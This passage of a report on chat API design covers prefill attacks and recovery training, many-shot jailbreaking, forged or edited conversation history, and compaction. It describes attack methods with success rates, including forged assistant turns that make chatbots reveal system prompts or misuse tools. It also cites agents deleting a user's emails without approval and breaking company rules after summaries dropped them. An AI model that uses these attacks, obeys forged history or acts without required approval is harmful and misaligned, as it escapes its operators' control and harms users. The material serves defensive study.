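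In the same retest, recovery training didn't protect every model against attacks other than prefill. Six attacks through the user's message succeeded 11.1% of the time on average across five models, the highest rate among the five defences compared. Most of that came from Gemma2-9B, where the training lowered the average only from 47.5% to 39.6%. The averages for the other four models were between 2.2% and 9.0%. Gemma2-9B's refusals apparently still depended on one internal signal, and an attack that suppressed it got past them.

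The low attack success rates for prefill itself also come from a limited range of openings. Qi and colleagues trained on openings of up to 100 tokens and tested on openings of up to 40, so their results are little evidence of what happens with an opening several pages long. Backtracking did fairly well on a different problem, openings that begin helpfully and only later turn toxic. On 100 such cases, it cut the attack success rate from 52–69% to 6–9%.

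Backtracking has a more basic limit, though, because it assumes that an attacker can neither write the special tokens nor change how likely the model is to produce them. A provider can enforce this on its own servers, but someone who runs the model on their own computer can block the token that starts a correction. Even on a provider's servers, an application that shows replies as the model writes them would display an offensive sentence before the model withdrew it.

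The zeros for consistency training come from 50 test cases per model. By a common rule of thumb, no failures in 50 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The score is also compliance with the prefill minus compliance without it, so a zero means only that the prefill gave the attacker no extra advantage. A model that already helps with half of all harmful requests could score zero, and the untrained Gemma-3-27B did comply with about half of them in one of the paper's other tests.

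If the developer writes the start of the answer, the software may skip the hidden section that contains the check, as with forced tool calls. If the developer can also write the hidden section, they can supply a favourable verdict. Answer-then-check therefore works only if the provider controls the hidden section. For one model, the method added about a third to the running time on a set of mathematics problems. On harmful requests it was faster than the base model, because it gave a short refusal instead of a long harmful answer. A variant trained to skip the check on ordinary questions runs about as fast as the base model.

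The INSEP paper also looks for defences that appear safe because they have damaged the model. In its comparison, an older method that trains against disturbances to the model's internal activations had an average prefill harm score of 0.003, even lower than INSEP's, but it refused 86% of harmless requests on Llama-3.2-1B. Models trained with INSEP kept most of their usefulness, but the paper doesn't test the method against fine-tuning on harmful examples, which anyone with the weights can do.

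All these experiments used fairly small models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Coalson and Hong also excluded models trained to reason, whose refusals may work differently. Both they and Qi and colleagues tested usefulness on ordinary requests rather than prefilled ones. A developer who uses prefill to set a format or finish a broken-off answer needs the model to continue from a harmless opening, while the defence teaches it to break off from a harmful one. A good model should do both, and whether it does needs to be tested separately.

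### Whether training makes a ban unnecessary

In the invented example, the chance of harm was the chance of an agreeing opening multiplied by the chance of harm after it. A ban on prefill stops attackers from raising the first chance by writing the opening themselves. Recovery training and similar methods reduce the second. If a provider only bans prefill, anyone who finds another way to get an agreeing opening still has a 90% chance of getting harmful output.

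Other ways exist. Some attacks search for text to add to the user's message that makes an agreeing opening likely. Others ask repeatedly under different sampling settings until the model happens to start badly. Neither needs prefill, and a ban would stop neither. Qi and colleagues tested both against Llama-2-7B-Chat, each on two sets of requests:

| Attack without prefill | Success before recovery training | Success after |
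|---|---|---|
| Optimised text in the user's message | 36.5% and 65.6% | 18.4% and 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% and 84.3% | 11.3% and 1.0% |

Recovery training fell far short of stopping the first attack, but it reduced other attacks that a ban on prefill would not have affected. This is the best evidence that such a ban partly compensates for shallow training. The ban blocks the most convenient way to exploit a weakness that remains in the model, and it can't do even that for open-weight models.

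Bans on prefill can also have gaps. Brůna and colleagues report that OpenAI's two main text endpoints ignore a supplied opening and start a fresh reply. Google's native endpoint for Gemini 3 no longer accepted prefill either, but another Google endpoint for the same models still did. A provider can easily fix a gap like that once it knows about it, but until then a model with shallow safety training has no other protection against prefill.

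However, the prefills that still work after training matter more than their low success rates suggest. Suppose a prefill works 3% of the time and an attacker can try twenty different openings. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that resists one opening will often resist similar ones. But Struppek and colleagues found higher success rates when they pooled many openings, which shows that trying more of them helps the attacker. A low average success rate for a single opening therefore gives little protection against someone who wants one particular dangerous answer and can keep trying. A ban on prefill blocks all of these attempts on the endpoints it covers.

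So training hasn't yet made a ban on prefill unnecessary for requests where a single harmful answer could do great damage. For other requests, the case for a ban depends on how often prefill gets past the model's refusals. If it succeeds half the time, the provider has good reason to withdraw prefill at once and better reason to fix the training. If it succeeds 1% of the time, as in the test of Claude Haiku 4.5, a ban prevents little misuse and still takes away legitimate uses such as resuming an interrupted answer. Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 before it began to withdraw prefill, so it already had a model that could apparently withstand most of the misuse, though this doesn't show how resistant its later models were.

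A provider that bans prefill should keep testing its models against it internally. Prefill is the easiest way to notice that a model's refusals depend on only the first few tokens of its response, and without this testing, the weakness may first show up through a different attack. Once the API stops accepting prefill, the provider may be the only party able to run the test on a closed model.

A ban on prefill also doesn't stop developers from writing complete assistant turns earlier in the transcript, including long runs of examples in which the assistant answers harmful requests.

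## Example dialogues written as assistant turns

The kitchenware shop's made-up exchange about delivery times is an example dialogue, which shows the model how to answer real customers. Developers call using such examples few-shot prompting, and each example is a "shot".

Developers were putting examples in prompts before chat models existed. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, made the technique famous. GPT-3 had no roles or turns and continued whatever text it received. A developer who wanted a translation could write a few English words with their French equivalents, then one more English word, and the model would supply the French. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the model learns the task from the prompt without any change to its parameters. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) credits GPT-3 with the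 first demonstration. Chat APIs later let developers write examples as pairs of user and assistant turns.

### What examples add to instructions

An instruction to be friendly but brief doesn't specify whether to greet the customer, how many sentences count as brief, or whether an exclamation mark is too much. Two sample answers settle all of this. They also help with awkward cases, such as a customer who received a kettle as a gift and has no order number. The developer could write a rule for that, but it's often easier to show a good answer.

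Examples can also teach things the developer didn't intend. If both of the shop's examples ended with an apology, the model might apologise to a customer who wrote to praise a saucepan. Anthropic therefore recommends varied examples that stay close to the real task. It still calls examples one of the most reliable ways to control format, tone and structure. It says they work with reasoning too, and suggests showing a problem, the method to apply and the expected answer.

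Strong models gain less from examples than weak ones, at least on tasks with a right answer. Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *TextReasoningBench*, compared accuracy with no examples and with four examples on five classification tasks. These are the results when the models answered directly, without step-by-step reasoning:

| Task | GPT-5, none → four | Qwen3-8B, none → four |
|---|---|---|
| News topic | 87.8% → 88.6% | 78.5% → 86.0% |
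| Type of question | 93.0% → 93.6% | 80.2% → 77.2% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 94.5% → 96.0% | 92.1% → 93.8% |
| Irony in tweets | 85.4% → 86.7% | 49.1% → 61.7% |
| Sarcasm | 82.8% → 83.9% | 32.1% → 43.9% |

GPT-5 gained at most 1.5 percentage points here, though with step-by-step reasoning it gained 3 to 4 points on irony and sarcasm. The much smaller Qwen3-8B gained about 12 points on both but lost 3 points on question types, perhaps because it copied the examples too closely.

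*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that adding worked examples to a prompt rarely improved strong models' performance on reasoning problems and sometimes worsened it. The examples mainly got the models to put their answers in the expected format.

These tests measure whether the model gets the answer right, but the shop wrote its examples to show the model how it likes to sound. A strong model can already recognize sarcasm and do arithmetic, but it can't infer this shop's preferred tone on its own. Small benchmark gains are therefore compatible with Anthropic's advice.

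### Three places for the same two examples

Suppose the developer has written two example dialogues, one about delivery and one about a missing order number, and inserts them as ordinary user and assistant turns before the real customer's first message. Nothing then indicates to the model that these exchanges never happened.

The developer can also keep the turns and mark them as examples. OpenAI's early description of its chat format recommended putting each half of an example in its own system message, with a name field identifying it as an example user or an example assistant. This preserved the boundaries between turns in the model's input and marked the exchange as an illustration.

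The remaining choice is to write the examples as text inside a single message. Anthropic currently recommends this, with each example wrapped in example tags so that Claude can tell it apart from the instructions.

Small models can do much better when solved examples are given as earlier chat turns than when they are written into the message as plain text. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested small open-weight models on 2,365 multiple-choice science questions, using the same two solved examples in both formats and four wordings of the instructions. Llama-3.2-3B answered about 88% correctly with no examples. With the examples in the message, its accuracy fell to between 75% and 78% for three of the wordings and to 37% for the fourth. With the examples as chat turns, it was about 89% for all four. Two smaller models showed a similar pattern, while Falcon3-3B did about equally well with both formats.

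Real conversation history shows a similar effect. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that three Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters did 6–8% better on a test of tool use when the history came as separate turns than when the researchers pasted it into one user message.

This is probably because turn markers show a small model where one question stops and the next begins. Neither experiment shows that the model has to treat the examples as real. To test that, researchers would have to compare identical turns with and without a note that they were made up.

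The format of the examples may hardly matter for larger models. *CLEVA* (2023), an evaluation of models on Chinese tasks, found that GPT-4 and ChatGPT were not sensitive to whether examples came as one string or as a dialogue. That result is old, but there is no obvious reason for newer models to be worse at recognising an example.

A developer who puts examples in tagged text still has to choose which message to put them in. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, tested the same block of five examples in different positions in the prompts of ten open-weight models. Examples at the start of the system message generally gave the most accurate and stable results. Putting them after the user's question changed over 30% of answers on question-answering tasks without improving accuracy. Larger models were usually less sensitive to position. The best position still varied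 with the task, and Llama 3 70B did far better on school mathematics with the examples at the end.

The best place for rules also varies by model. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) moved a block of 160 instructions from the system message to the user message. Claude Haiku's compliance rose by 6.6 percentage points, Gemini Flash's fell by 8.7, and Claude Sonnet 5's showed no clear change. Developers who care about differences of a few percentage points have to test the model they use.

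Security is another reason to prefer the system message. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* explains that Claude treats system text as coming from the developer and user text as coming from the end user, and follows the system text if they conflict. Example tags are ordinary characters, so a customer can type them too. If the shop's real examples are in the system message, a customer's fake example at least has lower priority.

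Examples written as ordinary turns also have to follow the API's rules about message sequence. LangChain, a framework for building applications on language models, warns that some APIs require a tool call to be followed by its result and then a reply. A developer who wants an example to show only an order lookup then has to add dummy messages for the rest, which can make some models perform worse. LangChain suggests comparing this format with examples written as text.

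### Hundreds of examples of a compliant assistant

The shop's two examples teach the model to write short answers. Someone else can write examples in which the assistant answers harmful requests, then add a new harmful request at the end. With enough examples, the model may continue the pattern instead of refusing. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) studied this attack on the leading models of the time.

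Five example dialogues had no effect on how Claude 2.0 answered harmful requests, while 256 consistently got it to comply. In a separate test of malign personality traits, around 128 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B all give the undesirable answers.

The effect followed a power law. If P is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful response after n examples, then on average

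−log P = C × n^(−α) + K

C sets how unlikely the response is at the start, α sets how quickly examples make it more likely, and K is a floor that more examples can't get below. The numbers in this table are invented, with K set to zero:

| Model | 1 example | 16 examples | 256 examples | 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 8, α = 0.5 | 0.03% | 14% | 61% | 78% |
| C raised to 16 | 0.00001% | 1.8% | 37% | 61% |
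| α lowered to 0.1 | 0.03% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 1.8% |

Lowering α makes a lasting difference. Doubling C makes the model look extremely safe in a short test, but an attacker can undo the improvement with four times as many examples.

Longer context windows made the attack practical. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a plain-language account of the research, explains that at the start of 2023 a model could read about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. A year later, some could read a million or more. Anil and colleagues used prompts of up to about 70,000 tokens, and the rate of harmful answers was still rising at that length. Larger models also learned faster from the examples.

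Harmless tasks followed power laws too, which suggests that the model learns to comply with harmful requests in much the same way as it learns the shop's tone. Anil and colleagues worried that a defence against the harmful learning might damage the harmless learning.

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activations of two open-weight models as they processed the examples. As the number of examples rose from one to sixteen, the activations for the same harmful request moved steadily from the region associated with harmful requests towards the one associated with harmless requests. Chen and colleagues argue that the examples act like a temporary round of fine-tuning on harmful data. Their mathematics relies on approximations, so it supports the comparison but doesn't prove that the two processes are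 the same.

The same paper reports more recent success rates for the attack, 63.5% on Llama-3.1-8B but only about 10% on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. More examples still helped the attacker on the more resistant models, and with 256 examples the rate reached 10.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3. These models are now old, so the figures are only a rough guide to how current flagship models would respond.

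### What reduces the effect

In 2024, Anil and colleagues found that further safety training mostly delayed the attack. They tried ordinary safety training and also trained models specifically to respond well to prompts with up to ten bad examples. Both made a harmful answer less likely when the prompt had few examples, but adding more examples eroded the improvement at about the same rate as before. In the formula, training raised C and left α almost unchanged.

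With 205 bad examples, the attack succeeded 61% of the time. Putting examples of refusals at the beginning cut this to 54%, while adding text before and after the prompt that cautioned the model against jailbreaks cut it to 2%.

Position may explain much of that difference. Chen and colleagues tested a single example of a refusal on Llama-3.1-8B. Placing it at the beginning lowered the attack's success rate from 63.5% to 58.0%, while placing it after the harmful request lowered the rate to 4.2%. On GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, adding it at the end cut the rate from about 10% to just over 4%. It hardly affected the models' usefulness and caused few extra refusals of harmless requests. The paper also reports that it reduced the success rate of two other attacks to exactly zero on all four models. That is unusual for a defence, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than the precise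 figures.

Ackerman and Panickssery had more success with training than Anil and colleagues did. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 conversations, some ordinary and some in which the assistant recovers after many bad examples. Half of the attacks used the model's real role markers for the examples, and the other half put the examples inside a user message with imitation markers. After training, 96–100% of replies were appropriate on every set of attacks, and adding more examples had much less effect or none.

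The training didn't stop the model from learning from harmless examples. It did as well as before on a puzzle that it could solve only by working out the rule from examples, and it refused fewer harmless requests. But when AI judges compared replies in ordinary long conversations, they preferred the original model's. Ackerman and Panickssery think their method worked where the earlier training hadn't because of the imitation markers in the training data. However, they limited their prompts to 8,192 tokens, so they tested at most 48 examples, compared with hundreds in the 2024 study.

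### Whether an example has to look real

Developers invent example dialogues to show the model how to write. The shop's answer about delivery does this even if no one ever asked the question, so it should work almost as well if the developer labels it as invented. A false record of what the assistant said earlier, however, works only if the model treats it as true.

A label may even improve the shop's assistant. Without one, a model could mistake the example for a real exchange and, if a customer asks for a summary of the conversation, include a delivery question the customer never asked.

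The best argument for unlabelled turns is that small models did much better when examples came as chat turns. Tool calls are another plausible case, because a real turn can show the call in exactly the form the model has to produce. But both benefits depend on the format of a turn, and the developer can keep that format while saying in the system message that the first two exchanges are invented examples. No ordinary use of examples seems to require hiding this from the model. A weak model might handle the added sentence badly, but that is worth testing before concluding that the model must be deceived.

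Attackers don't always need the usual dialogue format. When Anil and colleagues swapped the user and assistant labels, translated the dialogue, or replaced the labels with "Question" and "Answer", adding examples remained about as effective. If anything, the unfamiliar formats seemed to make the attack stronger.

By contrast, real role markers made a large difference on the untrained Llama-3.1-8B. On one set of harmful requests, about 55% of its replies were appropriate after 48 bad examples with real markers, compared with 99% when the markers were imitations. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect this is partly because the small model didn't understand the unfamiliar markers. If so, a rule against unlabelled example turns would protect weak models more than strong ones.

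The number of examples is a better warning sign than their format. Anthropic recommends a few well-chosen examples, and the attack on Claude 2.0 needed far more than five. But a provider can't just limit the number of assistant turns, because a long, legitimate conversation also has hundreds. If examples had their own label, the provider could count and screen them separately from the real conversation. A strict limit on examples would still hurt some developers, since harmless tasks also benefit from more of them. An attacker would also leave the label off, unless the provider could check that every unlabelled assistant turn came from its model.

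## Invented or edited turns presented as real history

Developers can invent or edit the conversation history as well as example dialogues. Many have good reasons for this, so a provider can't stop deception just by forbidding edits.

### Why honest developers rewrite history

Long tasks force developers to shorten the history, usually through compaction. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that most coding agents wait until the context is nearly full, then have the model write a summary and continue from the summary alone. When the researchers triggered compaction at 160,000 tokens, OpenAI's GPT models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run. A milder method replaces only old tool results with placeholders and keeps the rest of the conversation.

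Developers also remove text that should never have been in the transcript. Before sending the history again, the developer should delete a full card number that the shop's customer pasted into the chat, or an instruction hidden in the courier's note. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a guide to reusing Claude's earlier reasoning, tells developers who remove such text to also delete every thinking block after the first place it appeared. Claude then continues without them. This precaution makes sense because the reasoning may repeat the card number or follow the hidden instruction, and developers usually can't read it to check.

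Users also edit the conversation history. A customer who typed "toaster" instead of "kettle" corrects the message, and the application deletes the answer about toasters and asks the model again. A regenerate button similarly replaces an answer the customer didn't like.

Sometimes a developer edits earlier turns to correct the model's mistakes. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026), a model playing the controller answered "Roger" three turns in a row and missed a required handoff to another facility. When the researchers replaced its earlier answers with the true exchange, it made the handoff correctly. But across all the prompts and nine models, the true history did not significantly improve the main measure, similarity to the correct transmissions. It had the largest effect under one overloaded prompt.

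An application may send one question to another company's model and then return to Claude. Anthropic accepts this and tells developers to add the other model's turn to the end of the conversation as ordinary text and tool calls. Claude then reads another model's words where its own would be.

The corrected air traffic exchange and the borrowed answer are both invented history, because the model never produced those turns. But they don't necessarily mislead the model about anything important. The harm an edit does depends on what the model wrongly concludes from it.

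### Why a model goes along with its apparent past

A model tends to stand by what it appears to have said, just as it usually continues a refusal once one has begun. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), researchers got models to adopt moral positions they hadn't originally favoured, then argued for the models' original views. The models kept defending the planted positions because they had committed to them one round earlier. How the researchers obtained the commitment did not predict whether it would last.

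*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that the more wrong answers researchers planted in a model's history, the more errors it made later. Large models were also affected, but Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were not, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Being good at a problem doesn't always protect a model. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), GPT-4.1's accuracy on spatial puzzles was almost unrelated to its accuracy on the same puzzles after two wrong assistant turns (a correlation of 0.13). For Gemini 2.5 Pro the correlation was 0.73, so its original accuracy was a much better predictor.

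Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, took conversations in which a simulated user had revealed a task bit by bit, replaced every assistant turn before the last with "Acknowledged", and had the same model write its final answer again. Over 2,973 conversations with five models, the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller set, the gain was nearly the same when they padded the neutral text to the original length, so the effect doesn't come simply from a shorter context.

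Although that average is small, the effect is large in some conversations. Li and colleagues also selected 157 conversations in which the model failed a task with a right-or-wrong answer, but had solved the same task when it received it all at once. They then neutralised one assistant turn at a time and let the model redo everything after it. In 48.4% of these conversations, at least one such edit turned failure into success. Most edits across the wider set changed nothing, so a few of a model's earlier turns seem to matter a great deal and the rest very little.

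An invented conversation history can weaken a model's refusals, lead it to rely on false information, or make it treat an action as already done or approved. The evidence is stronger for some of these harms than for others.

### Weaker refusals

Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* (2025), a post by Azure's chief technology officer, Mark Russinovich, describes the Context Compliance Attack. The attacker adds an invented assistant turn to the history, so that a request the model would normally refuse seems to follow from something it has already agreed to. The accompanying paper of the same name (2025) contrasts this with attacks that need carefully built sequences of prompts or optimisation that takes a lot of computing power.

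Microsoft tried the attack on twenty models and found that it worked against most leading systems. It allowed up to five attempts at each task and counted a success if any of them worked, so the results don't show how often a single attempt would succeed. The models tested are also now old.

Microsoft's diagnosis has held up better than its results. Microsoft argues that safety work concentrates on the user's latest message, while systems accept the rest of the conversation from the developer's application with very little checking. It recommends that providers cryptographically sign the history or keep a limited copy on their own servers, and says that filters on inputs and outputs can help regardless of what the history contains. For open-weight models, it sees no complete remedy unless someone redesigns the model's input to carry signatures.

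Microsoft says that ChatGPT and its own Copilot are not susceptible to invented or edited turns because they store their conversations themselves. This keeps users from tampering with the history. On an API, storing conversations on the server restrains developers only if the provider also refuses to import invented turns.

Forged assistant messages can also get past the safety training of models that handle images, according to a 2025 study by Duan and Qian cited in *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and colleagues, 2026).

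Ordinary website visitors sometimes have the same access to the transcript as developers. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) examined 17 plugins that add a chatbot to a website. Eight of them, used by about 8,000 sites, had the visitor's browser send back the conversation history and never checked whether the visitor had changed it. Seven of the eight also accepted forged system messages.

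To measure the effect, Kaya and colleagues built a copy of such a chatbot for a shop selling water bottles and tested 11 models, with ten runs of each attack. These are the average success rates when the shop's system message firmly limited what the assistant should do:

| What the attacker wanted | Through an ordinary user message | Through a forged assistant turn |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal the system message | 0% | 38% |
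| Write computer code, which was not the assistant's job | 0% | 38% |
| Misuse a tool that sends notifications | 38% | 67% |

OpenAI's models followed the same pattern, although assistant turns have no authority in the company's published ranking. A system message that specifically ruled out coding cut the success rate of forged assistant turns on that task to 15%, but firmer system messages didn't prevent misuse of the tool.

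A simple fix for these websites is for the plugin to keep the history on its own server, as some other plugins already did. After Kaya and colleagues reported the problem, the maker of the most widely used plugin fixed it. The second most widely used plugin remained vulnerable but began to log a warning.

### False beliefs carried forward

A model may also accept a false statement because it appears in its own earlier answer. In their September 2026 study, Giovanny and colleagues tested this on GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite and GLM-4.5-Air. Each conversation had fifteen turns and began with four truthful ones. The researchers then introduced a false claim about mathematics, physics, history, chemistry or geography, and counted how many of the later replies accepted it. They ran 500 conversations per model and delivered the claim in five ways:

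| How the false claim reached the model | GPT-5.4 Mini | Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rewritten assistant turn | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| A chain of reasoning in the new message | 0.0% | 3.6% | 5.6% |
| A scientific paper cited by the user | 0.0% | 23.5% | 8.0% |
| Text made to look like a source the system had retrieved | 0.0% | 68.2% | 15.8% |
| An order to treat the claim as true | 0.0% | 94.0% | 84.2% |

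Only the first row involves a falsified history. In the other four, the claim is in the current message, so the high figures are weak evidence about forged turns. On this evidence, rewriting what the model had said was the least effective way to mislead it.

However, the claims contradicted facts such as the chemical formula of water, which a model can check against what it learned in training. The transcript is its only source for whether the shop promised this customer a refund on Tuesday, so a false turn about the conversation itself should be much harder to resist. The study didn't test any false turns of this kind.

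A false claim in the history could change the model's answer even on a well-known fact. In a separate test, the researchers gave the related GPT-5.4 model a very short history and asked for only the answer. With the false claim in its history, the model answered that one plus one is one, and the probability of the right answer fell from almost 100% to about 44%. It still answered correctly on the other four facts.

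The same researchers, Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026), then studied how an application can detect tampering. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* compares eight kinds of defence over 3,249 sessions. The simplest uses a hash, a short fingerprint of a text that changes if anyone alters a character. The application stores a hash of the history after each turn and recomputes it before the next. If the two hashes differ, the application restores the last good copy.

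The hash check caught all 126 edits on Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite and all 126 on GPT-5.4 Mini, and raised no false alarms in 600 sessions with an unedited history. The way hashes work nearly guarantees this result, and the model plays no part in the check. When the attacker could also replace the stored hash, the check caught none of 20 attacks. It also added a median of 12–14% to the time per turn, above the researchers' 5% limit.

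Detecting the edits made little difference to how often the models accepted the false claim. GLM-4.5-Air accepted it in 2.7% of replies with the check and 2.5% without it. The rewritten turn was evidently not a major cause of the errors.

A matching hash shows that the history is the one the application stored, but that history may contain false statements. The November study summarizes this limit as "Integrity is not truth." The check would protect the shop from a customer who tampers with the browser copy, but it can't protect the model from the shop, because the developer controls the check.

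### Actions that look finished or approved

When an agent can send emails or issue refunds, a false history can affect more than its next answer. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, froze agents partway through a task, edited the history, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. In 319 of these frozen tasks, the agent had entered a wrong value in a grid, such as the wrong venue in a weekly plan. The researchers left the wrong value in the grid and varied only what the history contained:

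| History given to the next model | Share of the next items it got right |
|---|---|
| Unchanged apart from padding | 50% |
| Rewritten so that the agent seems to have entered the correct value | 44% |
| Unchanged, plus a note with no useful information | 51% |
| Unchanged, plus a truthful note naming the error and the correct value | 66% |

The rewritten history and the truthful note both gave the model the correct value, but the note helped and the rewritten history did harm. The rewritten history probably made the item look finished, so the model left the wrong value where it was. Pakhomov and colleagues do not settle whether this is the cause, because the two edits also differed in other ways. For example, the note came from the user, and the wrong value remained visible beside it.

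In a second experiment, an agent tried to change a database through a tool, and the researchers controlled both whether the change took effect and whether the tool's reply reported success. When the change had not taken effect, a false report of success lowered the task completion rate to 28%, from 45% with a true report of failure. When the change had taken effect, a true report of success raised the rate to 49%, from 38% with a false report of failure. The pattern was statistically clear in six of the eight models tested.

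These mismatches also arise without an experimenter introducing them. In the runs that supplied the first experiment, agents declared 1,074 tasks finished. In 393 of them, the grid held a wrong value that the agent's own tool had confirmed as set.

A regenerate button can cause this problem even if the shop doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Suppose the assistant issues a refund and then writes a clumsy message about it, and the customer asks for a better one. If the application deletes the whole exchange, including the tool call, the model no longer has a record of the refund and may issue a second. The application has to either keep that record or reverse the refund.

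Pakhomov and colleagues tested false records of completed actions, not of consent. An invented turn in which the manager has already approved a refund would presumably work in a similar way, but their figures don't show how strongly. For anything costly, the refund program can check the shop's own records for the approval and ignore any approval that appears only in the conversation, which is a better safeguard than the model's judgement.

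### When the developer's code writes the summary

Compaction can drop an instruction to wait for approval even when nobody invents any text. Fortune (2026) reported in February that an agent built on the OpenClaw software had deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. Yue had told it to suggest deletions and wait for permission. In a post that Willison reproduced, Yue wrote that the large inbox had triggered compaction, and "it lost my original instruction".

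In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything without approval before compaction, but it did in 30 of them afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction to wait. Across their wider tests, summaries and other shortened histories kept an average of 17% of such instructions.

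*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models on workplace rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. No model broke a rule while the rule was in view. After the conversation was compacted into a summary, the models broke rules 30% of the time on average, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Among 81 summaries examined more closely, the violation rate was 0% when the summary kept the rule and 40% when it didn't. Cutting the summary limit from 300 words to 15 raised the violation rate from 7% to 28%.

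Developers may not notice when a summary drops a rule, because the agent keeps working. When Salle and colleagues had models rebuild existing programs from scratch, the first summary omitted about one of the task's three rules against cheating, and by the tenth about two were missing. Yet for the two models with the largest context windows, summarizing more often barely changed the scores. An agent can reread its files to see what it has built, but it can't recover an omitted rule that appeared only in the conversation.

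Suppose the shop's own code, not the model, summarises the long chat about the cracked kettle. In the original conversation, the assistant said it would ask a colleague about a refund, and the customer asked the shop not to cancel the rest of the order. The code replaces all this with one assistant turn, in which the assistant says it has arranged the refund. The developer only wanted to save tokens, which is the purpose of ordinary compaction, but the new turn takes the form of invented history and would mislead the model about the refund and the customer's wishes.

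Requiring the model to write the summary itself wouldn't solve this. Chen had three models summarise conversations for one another and measured how often each then broke five company rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 47% of the time after reading its own summary, but only 7% of the time after reading one by GLM-5.1. Each pairing had only 15 runs, but the difference is large. Whether a summary is safe depends on what it contains, and a signature would prove only where it came from.

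The shop's summary would be acceptable if it were openly labelled as a summary and kept out of the assistant's turns, so that the model doesn't treat the wording as its own earlier output. No experiment here compares the same summary with and without a label, but adding one takes very little effort. When Salle and colleagues replaced old tool results with an obvious placeholder, scores on reproducing research papers stayed close to those with ordinary compaction.

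It also has to be accurate about what has been done and what hasn't. For the kettle, that means writing that the customer has asked for a refund and nobody has approved it yet. The code can take this from the shop's order records instead of the assistant's promises. If the assistant made a mistake earlier, Pakhomov and colleagues' results support recording both the mistake and the correction rather than an account in which everything went well.

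Rules and permissions shouldn't go through the summary. Wang and colleagues built a component that collects the user's standing instructions separately and adds them after each compaction, which preserved over 90% of them. Chen put the rules back word for word, which took about 47 tokens, and violations fell to zero. In a smaller test by Chen, compaction left the system message alone, and the rules in it lost none of their effect. The shop should therefore keep its returns policy in the system message and copy the customer's request about the rest of the order exactly.

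Repeating an instruction doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow it. When Wang and colleagues restated an instruction like Yue's immediately after compaction, the agent still deleted emails without approval in 13 of 100 sessions. An application that must never delete without permission needs to enforce that rule in the delete tool.

The developer should also keep the original conversation, so that someone can check a disputed summary against it. The model doesn't need access to it. When Salle and colleagues saved the full history in a file the agent could open, no model did measurably better, and one older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored lower on reproducing research papers.

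A provider can offer a separate place for summaries and refuse them under the assistant label, but it can't tell whether a summary is accurate unless it also has the original conversation. A dishonest developer could still put a false summary of what the model had said in the proper place, though the label would show the model that someone else wrote it.

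## What authority each provider gives to each role

Giving a summary its own label helps only if the model has learned how much authority that label has. Each provider decides this for its own models, and providers differ in who may write messages in each role, how the roles rank when instructions conflict, and where in the transcript each role may appear.

Suppose the kitchenware shop's instructions forbid refunds on orders more than thirty days old, and the customer's cracked kettle arrived forty days ago. An earlier assistant turn, written by the developer rather than the model, promises a full refund. The customer now asks when the money will arrive, and the model has a tool that can send it.

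The table compares three commercial APIs and two formats for open-weight models: Harmony, which OpenAI created for its gpt-oss models, and the template for Alibaba's Qwen3. It shows the ranks providers intend, which models don't always follow.

| Design | Role | Who may write it | Rank | Where it may stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | system | OpenAI | below OpenAI's root rules, above all other messages | wherever OpenAI inserts it |
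| | developer | the developer | below system | anywhere |
| | user | the end user or the developer | below developer | anywhere |
| | assistant | the model or the developer | none | anywhere |
| | tool | a program | none, unless a higher instruction grants some | after the call it answers |
| Anthropic's API | system field | the developer | above the user, within Anthropic's limits | before all messages |
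| | system message | the developer | the same, and it overrides the system field from that point on | normally after a user turn, and either last or before an assistant turn |
| | user | the end user or the developer | below the developer; tool results count only as information | in the list of messages |
| | assistant | the model or the developer | none stated | in the list, but not last on recent models |
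| Google's Gemini API | system instruction | the developer | none stated, but it is meant to steer the whole conversation | in a separate field |
| | user | the end user or the developer | none stated | in the list of turns |
| | model | the model or the developer | none stated | in the list of turns |
| Harmony | system, developer, user, assistant, tool | whoever runs the model | in that order, highest first | system first, then developer, then the conversation |
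| Qwen3 | system, user, assistant, tool | whoever runs the model | none stated | system first; tool results go inside user turns |

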